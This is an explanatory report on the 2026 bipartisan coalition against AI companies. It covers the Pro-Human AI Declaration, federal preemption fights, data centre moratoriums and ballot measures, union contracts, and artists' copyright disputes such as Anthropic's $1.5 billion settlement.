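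Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, has built organisations meant for both parties. He is president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for AI safeguards. He and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, also founded Public First, a political operation with separate committees for Democratic and Republican candidates. Carson compares the coalition to the French Resistance, in which people with opposing ideologies fought a common enemy. The comparison fits a fight against one company or bill better than it fits writing rules that must last for decades.

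Humans in Control has a slower plan. Vael Gates, a researcher in the safety camp, founded it in January 2026 to build a cross-party grassroots movement. Paid staff train volunteers, who recruit and lead teams. In an announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, Humans in Control says it is concentrating on states likely to vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries, when candidates may still be deciding what they think about AI. It wants the next president to take executive action in early 2029, and it eventually wants an international agreement that nobody will build superintelligence without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

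The group talks about jobs, data centres, scams and child safety as well as catastrophe. It accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives. Jon Warnow, who helped found the climate organisation 350.org, became the group's director in August. He has far more organising experience than Gates, but conservatives who distrust climate campaigners may see him much as progressives see Kremer. The group admits that it is too early to know whether its volunteer teams will keep going without close direction from staff.

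### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

On 4 March 2026 the Future of Life Institute and its partners published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles that people on the left and right could sign. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that they wrote the list over several workshops and approved the final text in New Orleans. The organisations that signed include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, Progressive Democrats of America, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Humans First, PauseAI and ControlAI also signed. The individual signatories include Bannon, Beck, Nader, Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

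The principles come under five headings:

- human control, including off-switches and independent oversight of highly autonomous systems
- concentration of power, including opposition to monopolies and government bailouts
- family, childhood and community, including safety tests for chatbots
- liberty and human agency, including privacy and a ban on legal personhood for AI
- company accountability, including criminal penalties for some executives

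Under the declaration's demands, companies would have to label AI content that people could mistake for human work. Executives could face prosecution if their systems caused catastrophic harm or if they sold prohibited products aimed at children. The declaration also repeats the institute's 2025 call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Another principle rules out systems that can improve themselves autonomously, and sets no condition for lifting that rule.

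The text is vague about, or leaves out, the issues on which the signers' politics differ most. It asks companies to share AI's benefits "broadly" but does not mention taxes, wages or collective bargaining. It demands independent oversight but does not specify whether a new agency, an existing department or a private body should provide it. It also omits data centres, electricity, copyright, state laws and China, as well as discrimination, on which much of the AI ethics camp built its work. DAIR and AI Now are not among the listed organisations, although Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now, signed as an individual.

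The loose wording lets each side describe the declaration in its own terms. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, who signed it, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The progressive campaign group Ekō also asks people to sign it. Its *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026) blames billionaires who want to become even richer, and complains about spying, propaganda, and higher energy and healthcare bills. Someone recruited by one message might be surprised by the other.

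Such vagueness is normal in a founding document. One signer, the Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people's control over their data, endorsed the principles but noted that those on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. The declaration shows that these groups will appear together in public, but not that they would accept the same bill.

### How the Senate rejected preemption in 2025

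The alliance's clearest success came before the declaration, in a fight over preemption, where a federal law stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would burden small companies and help China catch up.

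The moratorium's opponents had little in common except that each wanted to protect a state law or the chance to pass one. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's protection for musicians against AI imitations of their voices, and said the moratorium would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Seventeen Republican governors defended states' right to govern themselves. Bannon considered the moratorium a gift to the technology companies. Democrats such as Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey were concerned about consumer protection and civil rights, and people in the safety camp wanted states to be able to pass laws against catastrophic risk as long as Congress did nothing.

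Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and partly exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. She withdrew a day later, after critics pointed out that the exemptions might not protect those laws in practice. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voted to keep it.

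The count exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted to remove the clause once it was clear that he would lose, and other supporters presumably did the same. Still, the result shows how useful a narrow, negative demand can be. Blackburn and Markey only had to agree that Congress should not stop the states. They did not have to agree on California's approach to catastrophic risk or on Blackburn's worries about conservatives.

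### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

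Raw Story reports that the White House revised the order after protests from Trump's base. The signed version asked for a federal law that would override state rules but not state child safety laws. It also criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, saying the law might force AI models to produce false results. These choices could divide the coalition that won in the Senate. Conservatives mainly concerned about children would have less reason to object, and progressives might have to defend anti-discrimination law without Republican help.

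In May 2026, Colorado weakened its law by replacing the original act with one based mainly on notifying people. It did so before any court had ruled on lawsuits from Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version dropped important requirements for safety and testing. A state can therefore weaken its law without any federal law forcing it to.

Trump's advisers published a framework in March 2026 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a theory that existing federal rules override laws like Colorado's when the two conflict. EPIC also disputed this theory, saying the commission has no power to override state law.

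The most serious attempt in Congress came from both parties. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have blocked state laws on developing AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use the models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and could have been fined up to $1 million a day.

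Safety groups opposed the draft even though it covered the dangers they worry about most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Carson, who called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Steinhauser praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little protection to justify restricting the states. Unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

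Obernolte and Trahan later introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, but would leave laws protecting minors in place. On 19 November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", which would let a state law stand if it was more protective than the federal one.

That would meet Carson's main objection. It would also remove much of what the industry wants from preemption, since companies would still have to follow stricter rules in California or New York. Someone would have to decide which laws are more protective, which is not always obvious, since a state might require more frequent but less thorough audits than Congress does. By the end of November 2026 Congress had not passed a preemption law.

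### Where left and right agree

Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, describe the two men's policy proposals as "far apart". However, the proposals are close on some subjects. The table compares positions common among conservative and left-wing opponents, though neither side is unanimous.

| Issue | Conservative opponents | Left opponents | Compatible? |
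|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | Protect children and the family from manipulative chatbots | Make companies legally responsible for harm to children | Yes, except on age checks |
| Jobs | Put American workers first, partly by limiting visas | Strengthen unions, tax automation, shorten the working week | Partly |
| Corporate power | Stop "Big Tech" from buying politicians and silencing conservatives | Stop billionaires from buying elections and keeping the gains | Yes, on company influence |
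| New federal agencies | Use the president and existing departments | Create a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Partly |
| Speech | Prevent censorship | Reduce disinformation and hate | Only on labelling |
| Religion and human dignity | Defend God's creation, family and faith | Defend people's worth as workers, patients and citizens | Mostly |
| Surveillance | Limit what companies know about people | Limit companies, police and immigration officers | Partly |
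| China | Cut it off from American chips and technology | Negotiate a treaty with it | Barely |

Child safety is the easiest subject for left and right to campaign on together. Kremer says she joined the campaign partly because of stories about chatbots manipulating children. In October 2025 Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors. Enforcement is difficult because a company cannot exclude children without checking everyone's age, and digital rights groups object to collecting identity documents from adults.

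The two sides can at least agree to track how AI affects jobs. Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, have proposed making large employers report layoffs caused by AI. Agreeing on how to respond to those layoffs would be harder. Sanders has suggested a 32-hour week and a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and few Republicans would vote for either.

The Humans First letter and Sanders's plan both call for government approval of AI before release, though conservatives who distrust Washington might be expected to oppose any federal review. The two sides differ over who should give approval. A new department would be permanent and could later answer to a president conservatives dislike, while Sanders has little reason to trust approval by Trump. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, which would use the existing Department of Energy, is a possible compromise.

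Disagreements over online speech could quickly divide the coalition. Kremer reminds conservatives that technology companies banned Trump from their platforms, while Ekō complains of "industrial-scale disinformation". A law requiring companies to remove false AI-generated political posts would please many of Ekō's supporters and confirm what Sacks says about Humans First. A law requiring companies to label AI-generated political posts would be safer for the coalition, because nobody would have to judge whether a post was true.

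Religious and secular campaigners can support the same protections for different reasons. A pastor and a nurse may both oppose a chatbot counsellor, the pastor because it imitates a person with a soul and the nurse because it gives bad care. Agreement on surveillance is harder. Left and right could both back a law that lets people delete their data from a company's systems, but a limit on AI used for immigration enforcement would probably lose most of Trump's supporters.

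On China, the order of events matters most, because Bannon wants separation first and domestic rules afterwards, and anyone who accepts his timetable could wait years for those rules. Separation and a treaty can be compatible. MIRI's draft treaty would impose export controls on countries that refused to join, so a ban on chip sales could put pressure on Beijing to sign. But China would have little reason to sign if the ban stayed in place either way, and Bannon has not offered to lift it in return for a treaty.

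### What strains the alliance

#### Elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. Two days later, Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute said that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI, but he named no candidates or races. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, however, write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Candidates who support regulation can win for other reasons, such as the other party's unpopularity.

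The result makes conservative allies more important in one way, because Democrats can hold hearings and write bills but need some Republican votes to get most laws through the Senate, and then Trump's signature. Activists whom Trump's voters trust might help with both. But Democratic leaders, with a majority of their own, may have less patience for compromise with people like Bannon.

#### Super PAC money

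Opposition to political spending by AI companies is one of the easiest positions for left and right to share. When Humans First was still bipartisan, it campaigned mainly for politicians to refuse contributions from major AI companies and their investors. At the assembly, Sanders challenged AI executives to stop funding super PACs that attack candidates who want regulation.

But industry money also funds campaigns for safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, part of Carson's operation. That July the group started a $15 million project to win Republican support for AI safeguards, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. The project could help keep the issue from becoming purely Democratic, but it also gives conservative critics a reason to say that an AI company is paying to persuade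 them.

#### Loyalty to Trump

Kremer avoids blaming Trump. She told the Washington Post that the fight is "really not about President Trump" and that lawmakers should do their jobs. This lets his supporters oppose the companies without opposing him, and she argues that he can be persuaded on issues. Her response to the voluntary review order shows the drawback of this approach. Humans First had asked for approval before release and received something much weaker, but calling the order a defeat would have meant criticising the president. Sanders can criticise Trump freely, so he and Kremer could tell their followers opposite things about the same decision.

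#### Fear of a partisan split

Felix De Simone of PauseAI US wants to keep AI from dividing the parties as climate change did, but some conservative writers already describe regulation as a Democratic plot. On the blog The Last Refuge, Sundance (2026) compares a planned "AI control bill" to the "takeover of healthcare" and argues that the largest technology companies want regulation to shut out competitors. Sacks made a similar charge against Amodei.

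Safety groups have also feared that popular concerns would push extinction risk out of legislation altogether. McCoy, who then led the left wing of Humans First, disagreed. He said in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that people talk about jobs and surveillance because they feel those things now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

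### Critics who reject the partnership

Some socialists think Sanders should never have shared a platform with Bannon and Kremer. The World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) condemns him and the union leaders Liz Shuler and Randi Weingarten for allying with "the fascist right". On this view, the partnership makes dangerous politicians respectable, regardless of what it achieves on AI.

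Less committed people have similar doubts. Before a Humans First day of protest in July 2026, some progressives wrote to Renee Spaziani, who was organising a demonstration against a data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, because they worried that Humans First supported immigration raids and opposed women's rights. Spaziani had not heard about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally until a journalist told her that day. She went ahead because she wanted to stop the data centre, and more than 30 people with varied politics came. A local protest can survive such a discovery more easily than a national coalition, since its members only have to agree about one data centre.

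Critics on the right say the conservative campaign is a front for effective altruists. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel, who wrote the essay that Sacks shared, calls Humans First a "censorship vehicle" built by left-wing effective altruists. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, accuses effective altruists of hiring Republican lobbyists as cover. It says the wider movement has spent $5.9 billion in six years, but that total includes many causes besides AI.

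Part of Schachtel's account is correct. Staff of the Center for AI Safety set up Humans First, and the center had received more than $10 million from what is now Coefficient Giving, funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer says her group has taken no money from Moskovitz and that he had not donated to the center for several years. That may be true, but a loan from an organisation he had supported is an indirect connection, and refusing to disclose its size adds to suspicion.

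The origin of the money does not prove that Kremer's supporters are fake or that she takes orders. She had her own reasons to distrust technology companies, and Allen worked on AI long before Humans First existed. He told NBC News that any attempt to tell him what to say would fail. His departure over the move to the right suggests that the founders could not hold even their first recruits to the original plan. If Humans First repaid the loan from small donations and published its accounts, it would be much harder to dismiss as somebody else's project.

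## Do data centre, union and artist campaigns want AI development stopped?

Most data centre, union and artist campaigners are asking for things that a county, an employer or a company could grant without slowing AI development. Even if Renee Spaziani's protest had stopped the data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey, every AI company could still have trained its next model somewhere else. Companies can also keep training models when nurses win rules about AI on their wards, or novelists win compensation for pirated books. Pause campaigners see all these people as possible allies because they oppose the same companies.

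### What residents object to

Electricity bills worry people in both parties. A large data centre often needs new substations and power lines, and utilities usually recover the cost through the rates all customers pay. Households can therefore end up paying for equipment that serves one company. Lorraine McAvoy, a resident, said of the cost, "It doesn't go to the developer" (Fortune, 2026).

Many residents also think they are getting a bad deal. In Democracy Now!'s *Astra Taylor on AI Data Center Resistance*, Taylor, a writer who co-founded the Debt Collective, says new factories used to bring jobs, even if they also brought pollution and tax breaks. She thinks a data centre brings 100 jobs at best, often low-paid work in security or cleaning. Neighbours may also get constant noise and fumes from gas turbines that were supposed to be temporary.

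Secrecy about data centres makes people angrier. In western New York, a county development body signed a nondisclosure agreement about a data centre planned beside woods that the Tonawanda Seneca Nation uses. The agreement keeps residents from learning which technology company the building would serve, according to Messersmith-Glavin's *Everybody Hates Data Centers*. Without the company's name, residents cannot easily check its promises or its record elsewhere.

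### What residents will accept

Most of these complaints could be remedied without stopping all construction. The examples below come mainly from *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) and Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs that tracks local opposition.

| Complaint | Remedy short of a ban | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Developers help pay for grid upgrades | New York's July 2026 policy package |
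| Tax breaks | Financial guarantees in return for the tax break | Ballot measure in Perry, Ohio |
| Water | Local limits on use | Ordinances proposed by the AI Now Institute |
| Noise and appearance | A smaller building, farther from homes | A developer's revised plan near Richmond, Virginia |
| Secrecy | Restrictions on nondisclosure agreements | Rules in some states |
| No say in the decision | A local vote on large projects | Ballot measure in Janesville, Wisconsin |

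Some remedies have support from both parties in Washington. Mother Jones (2026) reports that senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in early 2026 to protect customers from rate rises caused by data centres.

Local governments often use a moratorium to give themselves time to write such rules. By early November 2026, researchers at a University of Virginia lab had reviewed more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states, according to Hunter. The most common length was one year. Several places acted before any developer had applied, including Harpersville, Alabama, where the council paused data centres for six months after companies approached neighbouring towns. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes this as a new phase, in which local governments set conditions first and consider projects later.

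But temporary stops can last for years, as local governments have extended at least 25 of the moratoriums, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, runs through 2031. Some voters have chosen a ban rather than a moratorium. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 34 local measures to restrict data centres and approved 33, including bans in two Kansas communities and the conditions in Perry and Janesville. All 13 measures that favoured data centres failed, with an average of about 20% of the vote.

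These results show strong opposition to data centres, but a voter in Janesville who wants a say over projects above $450 million has not asked for a pause in AI. Others may be using the only vote they have. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls data centres a proxy for wider worries about AI and jobs, and quotes a Vox headline: "Americans don't know how to fight AI. So they're fighting data centers." Lower electricity bills would not satisfy someone whose real objection is to AI itself. (The next section covers what polls reveal about how many people feel this way.)

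Opponents of a data centre planned for Ypsilanti Township, Michigan, include people with each kind of objection. The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helped develop the first atomic bombs, plans to build it on land that the University of Michigan bought. Samantha Stewart, a local campaigner, told Messersmith-Glavin that her neighbours worry about their health, their bills and a park they love, while others oppose weapons research or fear that the building would become a military target. Quieter fans and a payment towards the grid would not address the last two objections.

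### How Data Center Watch counts

The most quoted figure about the campaign comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, which reports that 75 projects worth about $130 billion were blocked or delayed in that quarter. The total for all of 2025 was $156 billion, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that the total fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter.

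Data Center Watch's researchers search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. Their earlier report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, explains their categories and covers the period up to March 2025. A project counts as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it because of local opposition. It counts as delayed if opposition or a regulatory problem has disrupted the timetable but the developer is still seeking approval.

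Delayed projects accounted for $46 billion of that earlier total, and blocked ones for $18 billion. Some of the delayed projects had made progress. The city council in Fort Worth, Texas, had approved the zoning for one, and a Virginia county had approved another by three votes to two. The researchers also count each project's full value, so a short delay to a $10 billion data centre would add $10 billion to the total.

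A blocked project can reappear nearby. The largest blocked project in the 2025 report was a $14 billion plan in Arizona, which the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 after residents objected. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project in the same area with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats a resubmission like this as a separate project, so the original still counts as blocked. It also warns against blaming delays on local opposition alone, because power supply, finance and regulation matter too.

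The $130 billion is therefore best understood as the value of projects that ran into serious local trouble, including some that companies will still build. The method can also miss some of the campaign's effect, because it doesn't count projects that developers never propose in counties with moratoriums. Local governments passed more moratoriums in the summer of 2026 than in the first five months of the year.

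### State moratoriums

Maine nearly became the first state with a moratorium on new data centres. In April 2026 its legislature approved an 18-month pause on those that would use more than 20 megawatts, while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill because lawmakers would not exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The legislature failed to override the veto, but Maine did end its tax incentives for data centres and set up an advisory council, which gave opponents part of what they wanted.

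In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing data centre projects that need more than 50 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 40,000 American homes use. Hochul has promoted the use of AI in state government, so her order does not signal opposition to the technology, though developers may not see the difference. *New York's Temporary Data Center Moratorium May Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) presents the industry's worry that a 12-month delay is long enough to send investment elsewhere for good. Many residents would count that as a success. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that state lawmakers have passed a bill with stricter rules, which is on its way to Hochul.

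A moratorium can also be an election tactic. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced one before the midterms. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a scam that he would probably lift straight after the vote. Abbott lost, and then lifted it (Hawking, 2026, *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*). Hinojosa, who campaigned against "data center madness", has promised a new moratorium, but only until the legislature passes "real protections".

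### The national proposal

Food and Water Watch called for a national moratorium in October 2025. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that people mostly dismissed the idea "out of hand". Bernie Sanders took it up within months, with advice from the group. In March 2026 he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill that would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards.

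The AI Data Center Moratorium Act is where the data centre campaign comes closest to the campaign for a pause. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the sponsors call the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" for the safety of humanity. Many state legislators had already proposed moratoriums, but Sanders was one of the few to justify one in terms of AI safety, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Besides extinction, the safeguards he wants cover privacy, civil rights, electricity prices, the environment, limits on AI exports and a share of the gains for American workers, according to ZNetwork.

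The bill would pause construction, but companies could keep training models on the computers they already have. Its supporters also disagree about how much to pause. According to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff stressed her work on the moratorium but would not comment on Sanders's separate idea of halting the technology. Representative Ro Khanna backed a construction pause in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced data centres on communities, but he also avoided the question of halting AI. Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna are both possible presidential candidates, and a data centre pause lets them side with angry residents without promising to stop AI.

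Most lawmakers in both parties have rejected even the construction pause, PBS reported.

### Leverage or distraction?

Taylor and the organiser Saul Levin made the best-known case for local vetoes in a Guardian essay. They were answering Holly Buck, an environmental scholar at the University at Buffalo, who had called a moratorium a strategic blunder for the left. Taylor told Democracy Now! that she likes Buck's alternative, democratic governance of AI, but "you need to have leverage" to get it. Ordinary people have no direct access to President Trump and cannot match the industry's election spending, but they can fill a zoning meeting. AI companies need land, power and permits, so residents can make them stop and negotiate at each site.

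Levin is just as optimistic, telling Hayes (2026) in *How Communities Are Fighting AI Data Centers and Winning* that "there's so much power in this fight". Taylor hopes that politicians will respond with rules on AI, green energy and even a jobs guarantee. She also wants a debate about how much AI people want at all, for instance in schools or managing workers. In this view a moratorium is a bargaining position, and Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) says it "isn't the end goal".

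The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders sympathise with the residents but think their goals are too modest. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), they argue that campaigners tend to stop speculative projects that might never have been built, while well-funded ones go ahead. When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and obtained a settlement that let them build.

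Schneier and Sanders worry more that AI companies could lose many fights over data centres without much harm to their business. The companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, such as software, design and legal services, and might prefer an argument about data centres to one about who controls AI in hospitals and schools. Schneier and Sanders would tax AI computation, limit corporate money in politics, have states regulate AI, and build publicly controlled AI systems. They also think the construction boom could fade as smaller models run on people's own phones and computers. A movement organised around data centres would then lose its target, while the companies kept their power.

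Both sides want a veto to lead to something bigger, but they disagree about whether it will. Taylor can cite the national moratorium, which went from a dismissed idea to a Senate bill in about five months. Hochul and Abbott both acted after local pressure had built up. But leverage only works if the people who hold it can trade it for what they want. A county board can trade a permit for quieter equipment or money for the grid, but it has no power to trade one for rules on AI in schools. If 300 local governments each settle for local benefits, the companies will have satisfied their opponents one at a time, and nobody will be left to push for the national demands.

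#### Where the buildings go instead

Buck's strongest objection to a moratorium, made in Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026), is that it could move construction and its burdens to places with weaker environmental rules and cheaper labour. She would regulate AI as a public utility. Tract's quick return in Arizona shows how easily a project can move within one area. Superior, Wisconsin, passed its moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota, which suggests that towns know they may be next.

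In the interview, Taylor did not deny that projects would move, and replied mainly that people need leverage and may not want so much AI. A national moratorium would stop projects moving between states but could encourage them to move abroad. How much relocation matters depends on the aim. A family that wanted to keep its well and its quiet gets everything it wanted if the data centre is built 500 miles away, but the move does not help someone who fears superintelligence unless it delays the company a lot.

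### How much water do data centres use?

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. Many data centres remove it by evaporating water, which saves electricity but uses up the water. Others cool with air or circulate the same liquid in a closed loop, which usually takes much less water but more electricity. A developer can therefore reduce complaints about water use by worsening those about electricity use, or the reverse. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing the huge project in Box Elder County, Utah, has pointed to air-cooled turbines as part of his answer to protesters.

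The largest data centres can use as much as 5 million gallons of water a day, according to Messersmith-Glavin. That is enough for more than 16,000 American households at about 300 gallons each. Most data centres use far less. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data centre energy estimated that all data centres in the United States directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, which is less than ten sites would use in a year at 5 million gallons a day. The report estimated that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons, so the total also depends on whether power stations are counted.

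People in and around the safety camp tend to think campaigners exaggerate the water problem. Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, argued in the 2025 essay *The AI Water Issue Is Fake* that the industry uses very little water compared with farms and golf courses. He also found an error in *Empire of AI*, a book by the journalist Karen Hao that many critics of the industry admire. Its comparison of water use by a proposed Google data centre in Chile and the surrounding town was wrong by a factor of about 1,000 because of a confusion over units. Hao corrected it.

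Residents' concerns about their own wells could be justified even if Masley is right about the country as a whole. Officials in Independence County cited their limited local water supply when they adopted the moratorium that runs through 2031. The architect Marina Otero Verzier says in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* that data centres in Quilicura, on the edge of Santiago, have drawn cooling water from wetlands and affected the whole ecosystem.

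Better records would help both safety groups and counties. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would require quarterly reports to Congress on data centres' water and energy use. A safety group worried about repeating an ally's mistake could support the reporting requirement without endorsing any particular figure, and a county with reliable numbers could set a limit instead of a ban.

### Unions that bargain, refuse or build

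A union contract can only cover what an employer controls. A hospital can promise that software will not overrule a nurse, but it cannot stop OpenAI from training a model. Most union victories on AI are therefore rules about its use, such as the safeguards New York's nurses won after their strike in early 2026.

SAG-AFTRA's video game contract, for example, lets companies keep using AI but gives actors some control over its use and pay when it happens. Actors ratified the contract in July 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months that was largely over AI. Companies need a performer's informed consent to create a digital replica and must disclose how they use it. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike so that studios can't keep producing new material with their voices.

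Some unions work directly with AI companies. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced that it would open an academy to train teachers in AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The following year it signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Wanting good classroom software is consistent with wanting a prohibition on superintelligence, but the academy will involve the union in years of practical work with the companies, and signing the declaration commits it to very little.

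Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went further than most. Their six-year contract, ratified in February 2025, bars fully automated terminals. The ban applies only to certain ports and expires in 2030, and it does not stop engineers from developing the technology.

Outright opposition to AI is easier to find among academic workers. The Graduate Employees' Organization at the University of Michigan campaigns under the slogan "AI is not inevitable" and has joined the residents fighting the Los Alamos data centre. Messersmith-Glavin writes that the union regards AI as a dystopian force that data centres make possible. Nathan Kim, a union member who had previously helped run workshops on how AI affects workers, says he often meets Trump supporters through the campaign.

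The building trades have the opposite interest. The Saline Township data centre, which local officials tried to stop, is in the same Michigan county. OpenAI promised in *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) that the project would create more than 2,500 union construction jobs. For electricians and pipefitters, a moratorium means losing work now for benefits that mostly go to others. Their jobs also end when the building is finished, so they need a steady supply of projects. Taylor's complaint that data centres employ few people applies to the permanent staff and matters less to workers who move from site to site.

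These unions might support a rule requiring union labour or better safety on site, but they have a strong reason to resist a construction pause. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, represents building workers as well as teachers and nurses. It can easily campaign for limits on AI at work, because these do not harm its construction members. Backing the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would set some of its members against others. An international pause on training might divide its members less if it exempted ordinary data centres, but it would still cut demand for the largest ones.

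### Artists who want payment and artists who refuse

Writers, musicians and illustrators generally share the complaint that companies trained AI on their work without asking, but they differ over the remedy. The Authors Guild, the largest professional organisation for American writers, wants companies to get permission and pay. In February 2025 more than 1,000 British musicians released a silent album to protest against a government proposal that would have let companies train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Both demands are compatible with AI development, as long as companies ask first.

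Other artists do not want to license their work to AI companies. In June 2025 a group of authors published an open letter on the website Literary Hub asking publishers to pledge never to release books created by machines, not to replace staff with AI, and to hire only human narrators for audiobooks. More than 1,000 people soon signed. Licence fees could not meet these demands, because the signers object to the product as well as to how companies made it.

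#### What $1.5 billion settled

Anthropic's settlement with authors shows that payment can settle some copyright claims against AI companies. Three writers sued the company in 2024 for using pirated copies of books. In June 2025 the judge, William Alsup, ruled that training a model on books was fair use, which American law allows without the copyright holder's permission. But he ruled that this did not excuse downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library. Anthropic could have faced enormous damages for the piracy, and agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

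Anthropic's settlement pays roughly $3,000 per book, before legal fees, for about 480,000 books, and author and publisher usually share the payment. Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy its models or stop training new ones, and the deal covers only its past conduct. That may be a fair result for an author whose main grievance was theft, since the payout is large for a copyright case and many novels earn their authors less than $3,000 in a typical year.

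Many others got nothing, because authors could claim only if their book was on the list of pirated works and someone had registered its copyright in time. This excluded many books from outside the United States. Writers who wanted a right to refuse were in a weaker position after the case, because Alsup's ruling suggested that a company could buy one copy of a book, scan it and train on it without permission. Another California judge warned the same week that training on copyrighted books would often be illegal, so the law remains unsettled.

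Some writers thought the settlement was too small. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and five others, who had stayed out of it, sued Anthropic and five other AI companies. They pointed out that $3,000 was only 2% of the $150,000 that a court can award for each deliberately infringed work. Their complaint objected to companies disposing of thousands of valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates". But they were still asking for money, so a large enough payment could presumably end their case too.

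*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* helps explain why such a large payment changed so little. It examines 43 disputes, distinguishes compensation for individuals from both changes to an AI system and wider reforms, and finds that success is often partial or reversible. The writers who sued Anthropic won compensation. A licensing law would be a wider reform, and might slow companies slightly by making training data more expensive, although the richest companies could afford it most easily.

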